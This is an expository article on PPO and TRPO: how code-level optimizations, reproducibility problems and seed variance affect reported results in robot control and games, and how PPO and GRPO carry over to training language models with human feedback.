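# Code-level optimizations in PPO: findings from control and games, and what carried over to language models

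## How TRPO, PPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback work

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler replacement for the earlier trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Within two years, OpenAI was using PPO to train language models on human judgments, a procedure now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ChatGPT was trained with a variant of this procedure.

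The equations in the 2017 PPO paper fit on a page or two, but two programs that implement them can score very differently. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained two versions of PPO that share the same central formula. One followed OpenAI's public code and the other kept only the core of the algorithm. They tuned each version separately and trained at least 80 agents per estimate. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the first version averaged a reward of 3292 and the second 2735. On two other simulated robots, the averages were 2513 and 2142 (Hopper) and 806 and 674 (Humanoid). The first version scored 17 to 20 percent higher on each robot, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on any of them. The difference must come from something other than the formula, and finding it requires some knowledge of how the whole algorithm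 runs.

### Policies, critics and advantages

At each step an agent observes a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r. Its policy π(a | s) is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. The return from step t adds up the rewards that follow:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The PPO paper sets γ = 0.99 in all its experiments, so rewards much more than 100 steps away have little effect.

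Policy gradient methods, the family to which TRPO and PPO belong, make actions that turned out well more likely and actions that turned out badly less likely. They move the network's parameters in the direction

g = average over t of [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ ]

The first factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable. The second, Âₜ, is a number for how good the action was. One could use the raw return for Âₜ, and the gradient would be right on average, but it would also be very noisy, because the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of every other action in the episode. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state cuts the noise and leaves the average unchanged. The usual baseline comes from a second network, the critic or value function V(s), which predicts the return from state s. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage:

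A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. A positive advantage means the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

Nobody knows the true advantage, so the program has to estimate it. PPO does this with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed and popularized. It starts from the critic's one-step error:

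δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state exceeds its prediction for the current one, things went better than expected and δₜ is positive. GAE then adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, so the estimate has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ). This estimate is noisy, but a bad critic does not bias it. A γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, while a λ below 1 does so only with an imperfect one, and in the GAE experiments the best λ was much lower than the best γ. With PPO's usual values of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight of an error halves about every 11 steps.

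### TRPO's constraint and PPO's clip

Strictly, a policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data. Collecting fresh data takes a lot of time or compute, so taking many gradient steps on each batch would be useful. The PPO paper reports, however, that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large updates.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by limiting how far each update may move the policy. Write ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability ratio, the new policy's probability for an action over the old one's. TRPO solves

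maximize the average of ρₜÂₜ, subject to average KL(π_old, π) ≤ δ

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. The constraint is a practical stand-in for something stricter. What the TRPO paper proves is that performance never falls if each update maximizes the objective minus a penalty, C times the largest KL divergence in any state. The coefficient C contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², which at γ = 0.99 is 39,600, multiplied again by the largest advantage. With a penalty that heavy the policy would hardly move. So the authors swapped the penalty for a fixed limit (δ = 0.01 in their robot experiments), and swapped the largest divergence for the average over visited states. They solved the result approximately, with a conjugate gradient method followed by a line search. TRPO as people run it is therefore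 already some distance from its proof. It did work, though: it learned hopping and walking gaits where an older method with a fixed penalty never got the robots to move forward.

PPO drops the constraint and builds the limit into the objective, so that ordinary gradient descent can handle it:

L = average of min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2, the paper's best setting, and an action to which the old policy gave a probability of 0.10. The range then runs from 0.08 to 0.12. Four cases cover what can happen outside it:

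| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no gradient |
| +2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | pushes probability up |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no gradient |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | pushes probability down |

Once a good action has become 50 percent more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. If the action has instead become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other actions, the clip leaves the gradient that raises its probability unchanged. The clip only removes an incentive, so it does not pull a ratio back into the range or stop other samples' gradients from carrying the ratio further out. Every batch also begins with all ratios at exactly 1, where the clipped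 and unclipped objectives coincide, so the size of the first step depends entirely on the optimizer, as Engstrom and colleagues point out.

The PPO paper's direct evidence for clipping is a comparison of objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty instead of a clip scored 0.74. The objective with neither scored −0.39, which was negative because of a single task, HalfCheetah. The experiment changed only the objective, so it could not measure what the rest of the program contributed.

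### One iteration of PPO

A training loop optimizes the objective, and most of the programmer's choices are in that loop. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) counted more than 50 choices in on-policy training programs. One iteration of the loop works as follows.

1. Collect data. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps: 2048 in the paper's main robot experiments, and 128 in each of eight parallel copies of the game for Atari. The programmer decides whether to rescale or cap observations and rewards before the networks receive them. Robot policies sample actions from a Gaussian distribution, which will sometimes produce a value outside the allowed range, and the code must either cut it off or squash it. It must also treat an episode that merely ran out of time either as a real ending or as an interruption.

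2. Compute advantages. The program applies GAE to the batch, with the critic's prediction standing in for everything after the last collected step. The paper does not settle whether to normalize the advantages to mean zero and unit standard deviation, or whether to recompute them later as the critic changes.

3. Split the batch into minibatches. The paper's pseudocode gives only a maximum size. Andrychowicz and colleagues list four ways to do the split. A program can keep stretches of experience whole and in a fixed order, keep them whole but shuffle them, break them into single steps and shuffle those, or do the last and recompute the advantages before every pass. OpenAI's code shuffles single steps and computes advantages once, which the PPO paper does not mention.

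4. Make several passes over the data. For the robots this meant ten passes in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch; for Atari, three passes and 12 steps. Each step maximizes the clipped objective minus c₁ times the critic's error, plus c₂ times an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for staying random. (The main robot experiments used separate networks and no bonus.) The critic's error in the paper is a plain squared difference. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) allows either that or a clipped version in its account of the same loop. Also open are the networks' starting weights and any cap on the size of the gradient. The learning rate falls to zero over the Atari runs, a fact the paper records only in a table of settings.

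5. Make the updated policy the new π_old and go back to collecting. A run of one million steps repeats the cycle about 490 times.

Some PPO implementations set the lower limit of the clip to 1/(1 + ε) instead of 1 − ε, which raises it from 0.80 to 0.83 when ε = 0.2.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from two families of tasks. In the first, a physics simulator called MuJoCo models a robot's body, and the policy sets the torque at each joint. In the TRPO paper's version, Hopper has a 12-dimensional state of positions and velocities. Its reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, plus a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up, and the episode ends when it falls. Walker2d has an 18-dimensional state. Humanoid, a three-dimensional human figure, is harder still, and Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on it for two million steps, compared with one million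 for Hopper and Walker2d. The policies are small by present standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the PPO paper. In the second family, the policy plays Atari games from images of the screen. Reward sizes vary greatly between games, and PPO's final scores in the 2017 paper range from about −33 in Pitfall to 2.3 million in Atlantis, so code that must run on all the games has a reason to rescale rewards. PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 of 49 games. On final performance, it was best in 19, while ACER, a more complicated algorithm, was best in 28.

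### The same loop with a language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The next state is the old text with that token added. An episode is one response, which is only 24 tokens long in the paper's tasks on writing style.

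In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy starts as a copy of the pretrained language model, so it can already write, whereas a robot's policy starts from random weights. A second network, the reward model, provides the reward. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four candidate responses at a time, asked them to pick the best one, and trained the reward model to predict their choices. During PPO, the reward model gives each finished response a single score.

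A policy that chases this score without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Hence the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the usual per-token form:

rₜ = scoreₜ − β log[ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The score is normally zero until the last token. If β = 0.1 and the policy gives a token twice the probability that the starting model gave it, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. If the policy gives it half the probability, the reward increases by the same amount. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so the per-token penalties sum to the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues defined for the whole response.

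Unlike TRPO's KL constraint, this KL penalty measures distance from a model that stays fixed throughout training. TRPO limits only the distance from the previous iteration's policy, so the policy can move arbitrarily far over many iterations. The RLHF penalty keeps the text coherent and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted β automatically, by up to 2 percent per update, to keep the distance near a target.

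The objective carried over unchanged. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents PPO with the 2017 formula and explains the clip as a way to approximate a trust region without TRPO's heavy computation. Much of the code carried over too. Ziegler and colleagues took the PPO program from OpenAI's Baselines library, which Engstrom and colleagues later analyzed, and left most settings at their defaults. Two of the settings they did specify reflect the change in the problem. They made four passes over each batch with one minibatch per pass, which gave four gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the robot tasks. They also set the discount factor γ to 1, as nearly all RLHF code has done since. Lambert explains that the score applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to discount it. With γ = 0.99, only about 13 percent of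 the score would count toward a token 200 steps before the end.

The critic fares worse in this setting. It is typically another language model of about the same size as the policy, with the memory cost that implies, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a score that arrives only at the last one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and every token of response i gets the advantage

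Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO uses the other responses to the same question as the baseline. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, though many programs now turn the penalty off when training for reasoning. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update per batch, so every probability ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

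Even this short formula leaves the programmer a choice of standard deviation. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 1.73 if the code divides by the population standard deviation and 1.5 if it uses the sample version. Researchers disagree about whether to divide at all. With language models, the programmer must also decide how to average over responses of different lengths, which matters little for robots. If the code averages within each response first, as GRPO does, a token in a four-token response has a weight of 1/4 and a token in a seven-token response has a weight of 1/7. If it pools all the tokens, they count equally.

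### What counts as a code-level optimization

Engstrom and colleagues use the term "code-level optimization" for a change to an algorithm that appears only in its code, or that its paper describes as an auxiliary detail. They separate these from implementation choices that aren't intended to change the algorithm, such as whether to write the program in PyTorch or TensorFlow, two software libraries for neural networks. Dividing every reward by a running standard deviation is a code-level optimization because the programmer intends it to change how training operates.

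"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" lists nine code-level optimizations in the Baselines version of PPO. Four apply to data from the environment: scaling rewards, clipping rewards, normalizing observations and clipping observations. Two concern the networks, which start from orthogonal weight matrices scaled layer by layer and use tanh activations. The other three affect the updates: a learning rate that decreases during training on some tasks, a cap of 0.5 on the gradient's overall norm, and a clipped loss for the critic.

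Almost none of these changes are specific to PPO, and they fit TRPO with little adaptation. This let Engstrom and colleagues show that the changes affected the final score more than the choice between the two algorithms did. The weaker of the two PPO programs they compared, PPO-M (for "minimal"), leaves out all nine changes.

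## The reproducibility studies of 2017 and 2018

Doubts about published scores in reinforcement learning predate Engstrom and colleagues' list of nine changes. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) compared the results that different papers had reported for TRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The highest average return was 4855 with the original code, 4734 in a paper that used TRPO as a baseline, and 2889 in another such paper. The runs ranged from about 10,000 to 30,000 episodes, which may account for part of the gap. Still, whether a new method with a return of 4000 appears to beat TRPO depends on which figure its authors choose for comparison.

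Islam and colleagues then ran TRPO themselves, along with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. They changed one setting at a time and averaged five runs for each. On HalfCheetah, a policy network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units clearly outperformed two smaller networks for both algorithms. The papers that had used TRPO and DDPG as baselines had given them smaller networks, so they had compared their new methods against weakened baselines. Two earlier papers had reported that DDPG worked best with rewards multiplied by 0.1, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without scaling the rewards.

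### The same algorithm in three programs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) extended this work to PPO and to ACKTR, another trust region method. They used five seeds per setting (a seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator) and trained for two million steps. In their best-known experiment, they ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same policy network. The table gives the average final return and its standard error.

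| Program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

The Baselines program has the highest score on Hopper and by far the lowest on HalfCheetah, so the results don't show which of the three implementations is best. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause of the differences. According to the supplement, the rllab version offered only a linear critic, and for one set of curves the other two programs used batches of 20,000 steps, against 5,000 for Baselines. If a paper says only "we compared against TRPO", readers can't tell which implementation, critic or batch size was used.

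Network size mattered even more for PPO. With two hidden layers of 64 units, PPO averaged 2201 on HalfCheetah and 2790 on Hopper. With layers of 400 and 300 units and everything else at its default, it averaged −1180 on HalfCheetah and 61 on Hopper. Updates to the larger network also moved the policy further, with a KL divergence 33.5 times higher on average, although the clip range was the same. Islam and colleagues had previously found that networks of this larger size worked best for TRPO and DDPG.

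For reward scale, Henderson and colleagues multiplied DDPG's rewards by a series of constants. Factors of 1 and 10 often did well, while DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah with factors below 0.01. The pattern varied between robots. It also changed when they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and this suggests that the reward scale acts through the network's gradients. (PPO's reward scaling in Baselines is a different operation, since its divisor changes during training.)

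### Why five seeds are too few

Both papers also report a test in which only the random seed changed. The researchers ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs at random into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, with an average t-statistic of −9.09 and p = 0.0016 over all of training. On Hopper, the same kind of split gave no significant difference (p = 0.18). Both papers print the same t-statistic, so this is one experiment and not an independent replication. A single split also cannot show how often seeds alone produce such a difference.

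In Henderson and colleagues' results, PPO averaged 2201 on HalfCheetah with a standard error of 323 over five seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 720 between individual runs (323 × √5). If a change truly added 10 percent, or 220 points, and the old and new versions were each tested on five seeds, the standard error of the difference would be 720 × √(2/5), or about 455, twice the size of the effect. The better version would score lower in roughly three comparisons out of ten. Even if the measured difference were exactly 220, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −830 to +1270. With three seeds each, the better version would score lower 35 percent of the time.

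Detecting this 10 percent improvement four times out of five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would take about 170 seeds per version. Detecting a 25 percent improvement would take 27. On Hopper, where PPO's standard error was only 62, about five seeds are enough to detect a 10 percent improvement. The number of seeds needed therefore depends on the task, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) uses this kind of power calculation to choose it.

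Henderson and colleagues ran a similar check by simulation. They scaled up their results by 25 percent, resampled the five runs many times, and counted how often a significant gain appeared. With PPO, it appeared in every simulation on Hopper but in only about 10 percent on HalfCheetah, where 28 percent gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

Most of the papers that Islam and colleagues surveyed used three to five runs, and the paper that introduced ACKTR reported its best two or three. Islam and colleagues also found public code written to search for the best random seed.

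### Gains with the wrong explanation

More seeds can show that a gain is real, but they cannot explain where it comes from. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, examined a group of methods whose reported gains had a neat theoretical explanation. The usual baseline depends only on the state. Several papers had proposed baselines φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. Subtracting one of these shifts the gradient's average, so the methods add a term to correct for it:

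g = average of [ (Â − φ(s, a)) ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ E φ(s, a) ]

Here E is the average over the actions the policy might take in state s. In theory, this removes more noise than a state-only baseline can, without adding bias.

Tucker and colleagues divided the gradient's variance into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it samples there, and everything that happens afterwards. The baseline affects only the part due to the sampled action. They measured all three parts during TRPO training on Humanoid and HalfCheetah and found that a learned action-dependent baseline left about as much variance as a learned state-only baseline. Because variance reduction could not explain the published gains, they read the published code to look for another cause.

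The code for two of the methods, Q-Prop and IPG, divided the first term of the formula by its standard deviation over the batch but did not rescale the correction term, which biased the gradient. Over ten seeds, Q-Prop as released beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. When Tucker and colleagues divided both terms by the same number, as the theory requires, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO. The gain came from applying advantage normalization to only one term, which the Q-Prop paper had not described.

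A third method, based on Stein's identity, had reportedly cut the variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced the reduction to a badly fitted critic. With a poor critic, the GAE advantages do not average to zero, and almost any extra baseline helps. A state-only baseline in the same program cut the variance by a similar amount. The program also fitted its baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch, which is another source of bias because a flexible enough network could memorize the batch and subtract the entire learning signal. When the program instead used the baseline before refitting it, the state-only and action-dependent versions performed equally well. The biased version still scored best on Humanoid, but it was unstable on HalfCheetah.

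The fourth method, LAX, had bugs in the code for its robot experiments. The code used a different advantage estimator for LAX than for the method it was compared with, and measured the variance of a gradient that neither method used. After the bug fixes, LAX showed no improvement over a state-only baseline.

By these measurements, a more accurate critic would reduce the noise far more than an action-dependent baseline. The robot tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, so the expected return shrinks toward the end of an episode, but the usual critic does not receive the time left as an input. Tucker and colleagues had the critic predict an average future reward, multiplied that prediction by the discounted time remaining, and added a learned offset. TRPO with this critic beat TRPO with an action-dependent baseline on all three robots they tried, though with only five seeds.

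### Linear policies and random search

Other researchers questioned the benchmarks themselves. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) replaced the multilayer neural network with two simpler policies. In the simplest, each joint torque is a weighted sum of the observations plus noise. The other, which they call the RBF policy, first passes the observations through fixed random sine functions. They trained both on three seeds with the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, and compared the results with TRPO scores from a public leaderboard.

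The RBF policy had a higher average score than TRPO on HalfCheetah (6477 against 4800), Walker2d (5631 against 5594) and Swimmer (361 against 131), but a lower one on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid. The paper's claim that this policy wins on five of the six tasks holds only without action noise at test time. The linear policy beat TRPO only on Swimmer, but it got within 10 percent of TRPO on Humanoid (5873 against 6482), which many people had thought needed a deep network. The gaits were also fragile. The walker starts every training episode upright and close to its normal stride, and after a small push the trained walker fell and could not get up.

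*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) dropped the policy gradient as well. Augmented random search (ARS) starts from a linear policy with all weights at zero. It runs one episode with a random perturbation added to the weights and another with the same perturbation subtracted, then moves the weights toward whichever did better, in proportion to the difference. Each update averages over many perturbations, and the method needs no critic. The table shows the highest average reward within a million steps, over three seeds.

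| Task | ARS | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | about 110 | about 120 |
| Hopper | 3047 | about 2300 | about 2000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2345 | about 1900 | about 0 |
| Walker2d | 894 | about 3500 | about 1000 |

ARS wins three of the four comparisons, but the setup favors it. Mania and colleagues read the PPO and TRPO scores off the graphs in the PPO paper, and they tuned ARS on the same three seeds that they report. During training, they also removed the bonus for staying upright, because ARS otherwise produced robots that stood still. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives one reason why such a crude search can compete. In its example, exploring random actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, while the policy has only 17 parameters.

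ARS also depended on code-level optimizations. Mania and colleagues could not train it on Humanoid until they normalized the observations by a running mean and standard deviation, as Baselines does for PPO. They also divided each update by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without this, steps late in Humanoid training would have been about a thousand times larger than those at the start.

ARS takes little compute, which made it practical to test 100 seeds per task. It succeeded on about 70 percent of seeds, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded on 20 percent. On Humanoid, the robot learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards with some seeds.

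### Interval estimates and the interquartile mean

Few researchers have the compute to run 100 seeds with a deep network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for methods that make better use of three to ten. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with about two hours of play per game, and then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper would have reported. It took 50 to 100 runs to reliably estimate the median score across games, which was the usual summary, and at least one published ranking of two algorithms was probably backwards.

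Agarwal and colleagues first recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. Their program redraws the runs of each game with replacement and recomputes the overall score, thousands of times, then reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 9.7, the mean is 1.63, mostly because of the 9.7. The median is 0.4 and depends on only two of the scores. The interquartile mean averages the middle four, which gives 0.5. In their tests, the interquartile mean had much narrower intervals than the median.

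Henderson and colleagues wanted more significance testing, but Agarwal and colleagues advise against it because people often mistake a "not significant" result from a few runs for proof of no effect. The newer tools have spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both but also adds a significance test.

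A summary statistic cannot add information that the runs lack. Agarwal and colleagues found that their own intervals are too narrow with three runs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the interquartile mean of three seeds as (0.25R₁ + R₂ + 0.25R₃) / 1.5, with the returns in rising order, so two thirds of the weight falls on the middle run. If an algorithm succeeds on 20 percent of seeds, as ARS did on Walker2d, an interquartile mean for that task alone discards every success, because it drops the top quarter of runs.

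Mania and colleagues objected that papers count the steps in the final training run but not those used for tuning, a problem that running more seeds does not fix. In their thought experiment, a researcher tries step sizes for a simple optimization problem until one of them solves it in a single step, and then reports that the method needs one step. Mania and colleagues recommended using separate tasks for tuning and evaluation, but added that this would not rule out an algorithm that exploits quirks of the simulator.

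Confidence intervals over seeds also don't cover differences between programs. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the standard errors were 140 in the original code and 256 in Baselines, but the two programs' mean returns differed by more than 1700. Running more seeds would make each program's estimate more precise but would not account for this difference.

### Seed variance in mathematics benchmarks

Reproducibility is also a problem for language models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested models that various groups had trained to solve mathematics problems, many of them with GRPO or similar algorithms. A popular test was the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam with 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. The seed in these tests only affects which tokens the trained model samples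 when it writes its answers, whereas a new seed in the robot studies meant training a new policy.

Over 20 seeds, a single model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Running the same model on different computer clusters shifted its AIME score by as much as 8 points. One model scored 22.2 percent with one evaluation program and 17.7 percent with another, although a second model scored 26.6 percent with both. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

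They applied this standard to models that other groups had produced by further training R1-Distill 1.5B, a small DeepSeek model. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
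| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. Of the models trained from this starting point, they judged only DeepScaleR's improvement robust across benchmarks.

STILL-3's 6-point lead on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 standard errors, so random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain it. On the 2025 exam, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret drops like this as overfitting to the older exam. Some of the drop could also be due to chance in which 30 problems each exam contains, which running more seeds can't average out.

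Larger effects on larger tests were easy to confirm. Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 79.4 percent on a set of 500 problems, compared with 64.3 percent for the original model. The standard deviations were half a point or less. So the negative results apply to small gains over a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model, and to the small open models of early 2025.

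Ten evaluation seeds also don't capture the variation between training runs that Islam and Henderson had measured. Each row of the table describes one trained model, so the figures don't show how much the result would change if the same code were used to train a second one. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Jordan and colleagues that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning methods is computationally infeasible. That is debatable for robot control policies with two small hidden layers, since Engstrom and colleagues used 80 agents per estimate. For a language model, 80 training runs per setting would be far more expensive.

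## PPO against TRPO with the code held equal

Schulman and colleagues reported in 2017 that PPO beat TRPO and four other algorithms on almost all of the simulated robots they tried. Most readers credited clipping because it was the new idea. But Engstrom and colleagues found that OpenAI's PPO program contained nine code-level optimizations that the corresponding TRPO program lacked, so the comparison had changed both the algorithm and the code. They tested each algorithm with and without these optimizations. The conference version of their paper, *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, attributes most of PPO's gain over TRPO to the code. Their scores support this, though the details differ considerably between robots.

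### Nine optimizations and a test of four

| Optimization | What OpenAI's PPO program does | In the ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the critic's prediction can usefully move, with the same ε as the ratio clip | yes |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum | yes |
| Initialization | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale for each layer | yes |
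| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate of Adam, the optimizer, during training on some tasks | yes |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually ±5 or ±10 | no |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1 | no |
| Observation clipping | Cuts observations off, usually at ±10 | no |
| Tanh activations | Applies the hyperbolic tangent between layers | no |
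| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the gradient when its overall norm exceeds 0.5 | no |

A full ablation tries every combination of settings. Nine on-off choices have 512 combinations, and Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power for only the first four choices, which have 16. They trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with each combination, using five random seeds and a grid of learning rates. For each combination, they kept only the five runs at the learning rate with the best average, which left 80 agents per robot. Each optimization was on in 40 of these agents and off in the other 40, with the other three settings balanced between the two groups.

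The separate search for a learning rate makes the test fairer. With a single fixed rate, an optimization could look useful only because it suited that rate.

Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a significant effect on the final rewards, and PPO needed them to reach its highest reward within the grid. Engstrom and colleagues do not list value clipping among them. They present the results as histograms without effect sizes, so the ablation does not rank the three optimizations or measure how much each depends on the others.

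### Five versions of two algorithms

For the main comparison, Engstrom and colleagues defined three new versions:

- PPO-M is PPO without the optimizations: it trains the critic on a plain squared error, leaves rewards unscaled, and uses the default initialization and a fixed learning rate.
- TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's optimizations. TRPO does not use Adam to update its policy, so a schedule that changes the KL limit during training takes the place of learning-rate annealing.
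- PPO-NoClip has code-level optimizations but no working clip, because ε is set to 10³².

The table shows the average reward, with the 95% confidence interval in parentheses.

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO+ | PPO-M | PPO | PPO-NoClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 (2709–2873) | 3050 (2976–3126) | 2735 (2602–2866) | 3292 (3157–3426) | 2867 (2701–3024) |
| Hopper | 2043 (1948–2136) | 2466 (2381–2549) | 2142 (2008–2279) | 2513 (2391–2632) | 2371 (2316–2424) |
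| Humanoid | 586 (576–596) | 1030 (979–1083) | 674 (656–695) | 806 (785–827) | 831 (798–869) |

### How much of the gap is code?

On Walker2d, PPO beats TRPO by 501 points. Adding PPO's code-level optimizations to TRPO produces TRPO+ and raises the score by 259 points, and replacing TRPO's update step with PPO's then adds another 242. If the update step is replaced first, TRPO becomes PPO-M and loses 56 points, and the optimizations then add 557. The optimizations therefore account for 52 percent of the gap in the first order and 111 percent in the second.

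Neither order is more correct, so a reasonable summary is the average of the two, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The code's share is (259 + 557)/2 = 408 points, and the step's share is (242 − 56)/2 = 93. The same arithmetic works for the other robots:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO minus TRPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Code, if changed first | 259 | 423 | 444 |
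| Code, if changed second | 557 | 371 | 132 |
| **Code, average** | **408** | **397** | **288** |
| Step, if changed first | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| Step, if changed second | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| **Step, average** | **93** | **73** | **−68** |

If the four estimates for each robot are independent, combining their intervals gives the averages a margin of about ±110 points on Walker2d and Hopper, and ±30 on Humanoid. The code's average contribution is well above zero on all three robots. The step's is distinguishable from zero only on Humanoid, where it favors TRPO.

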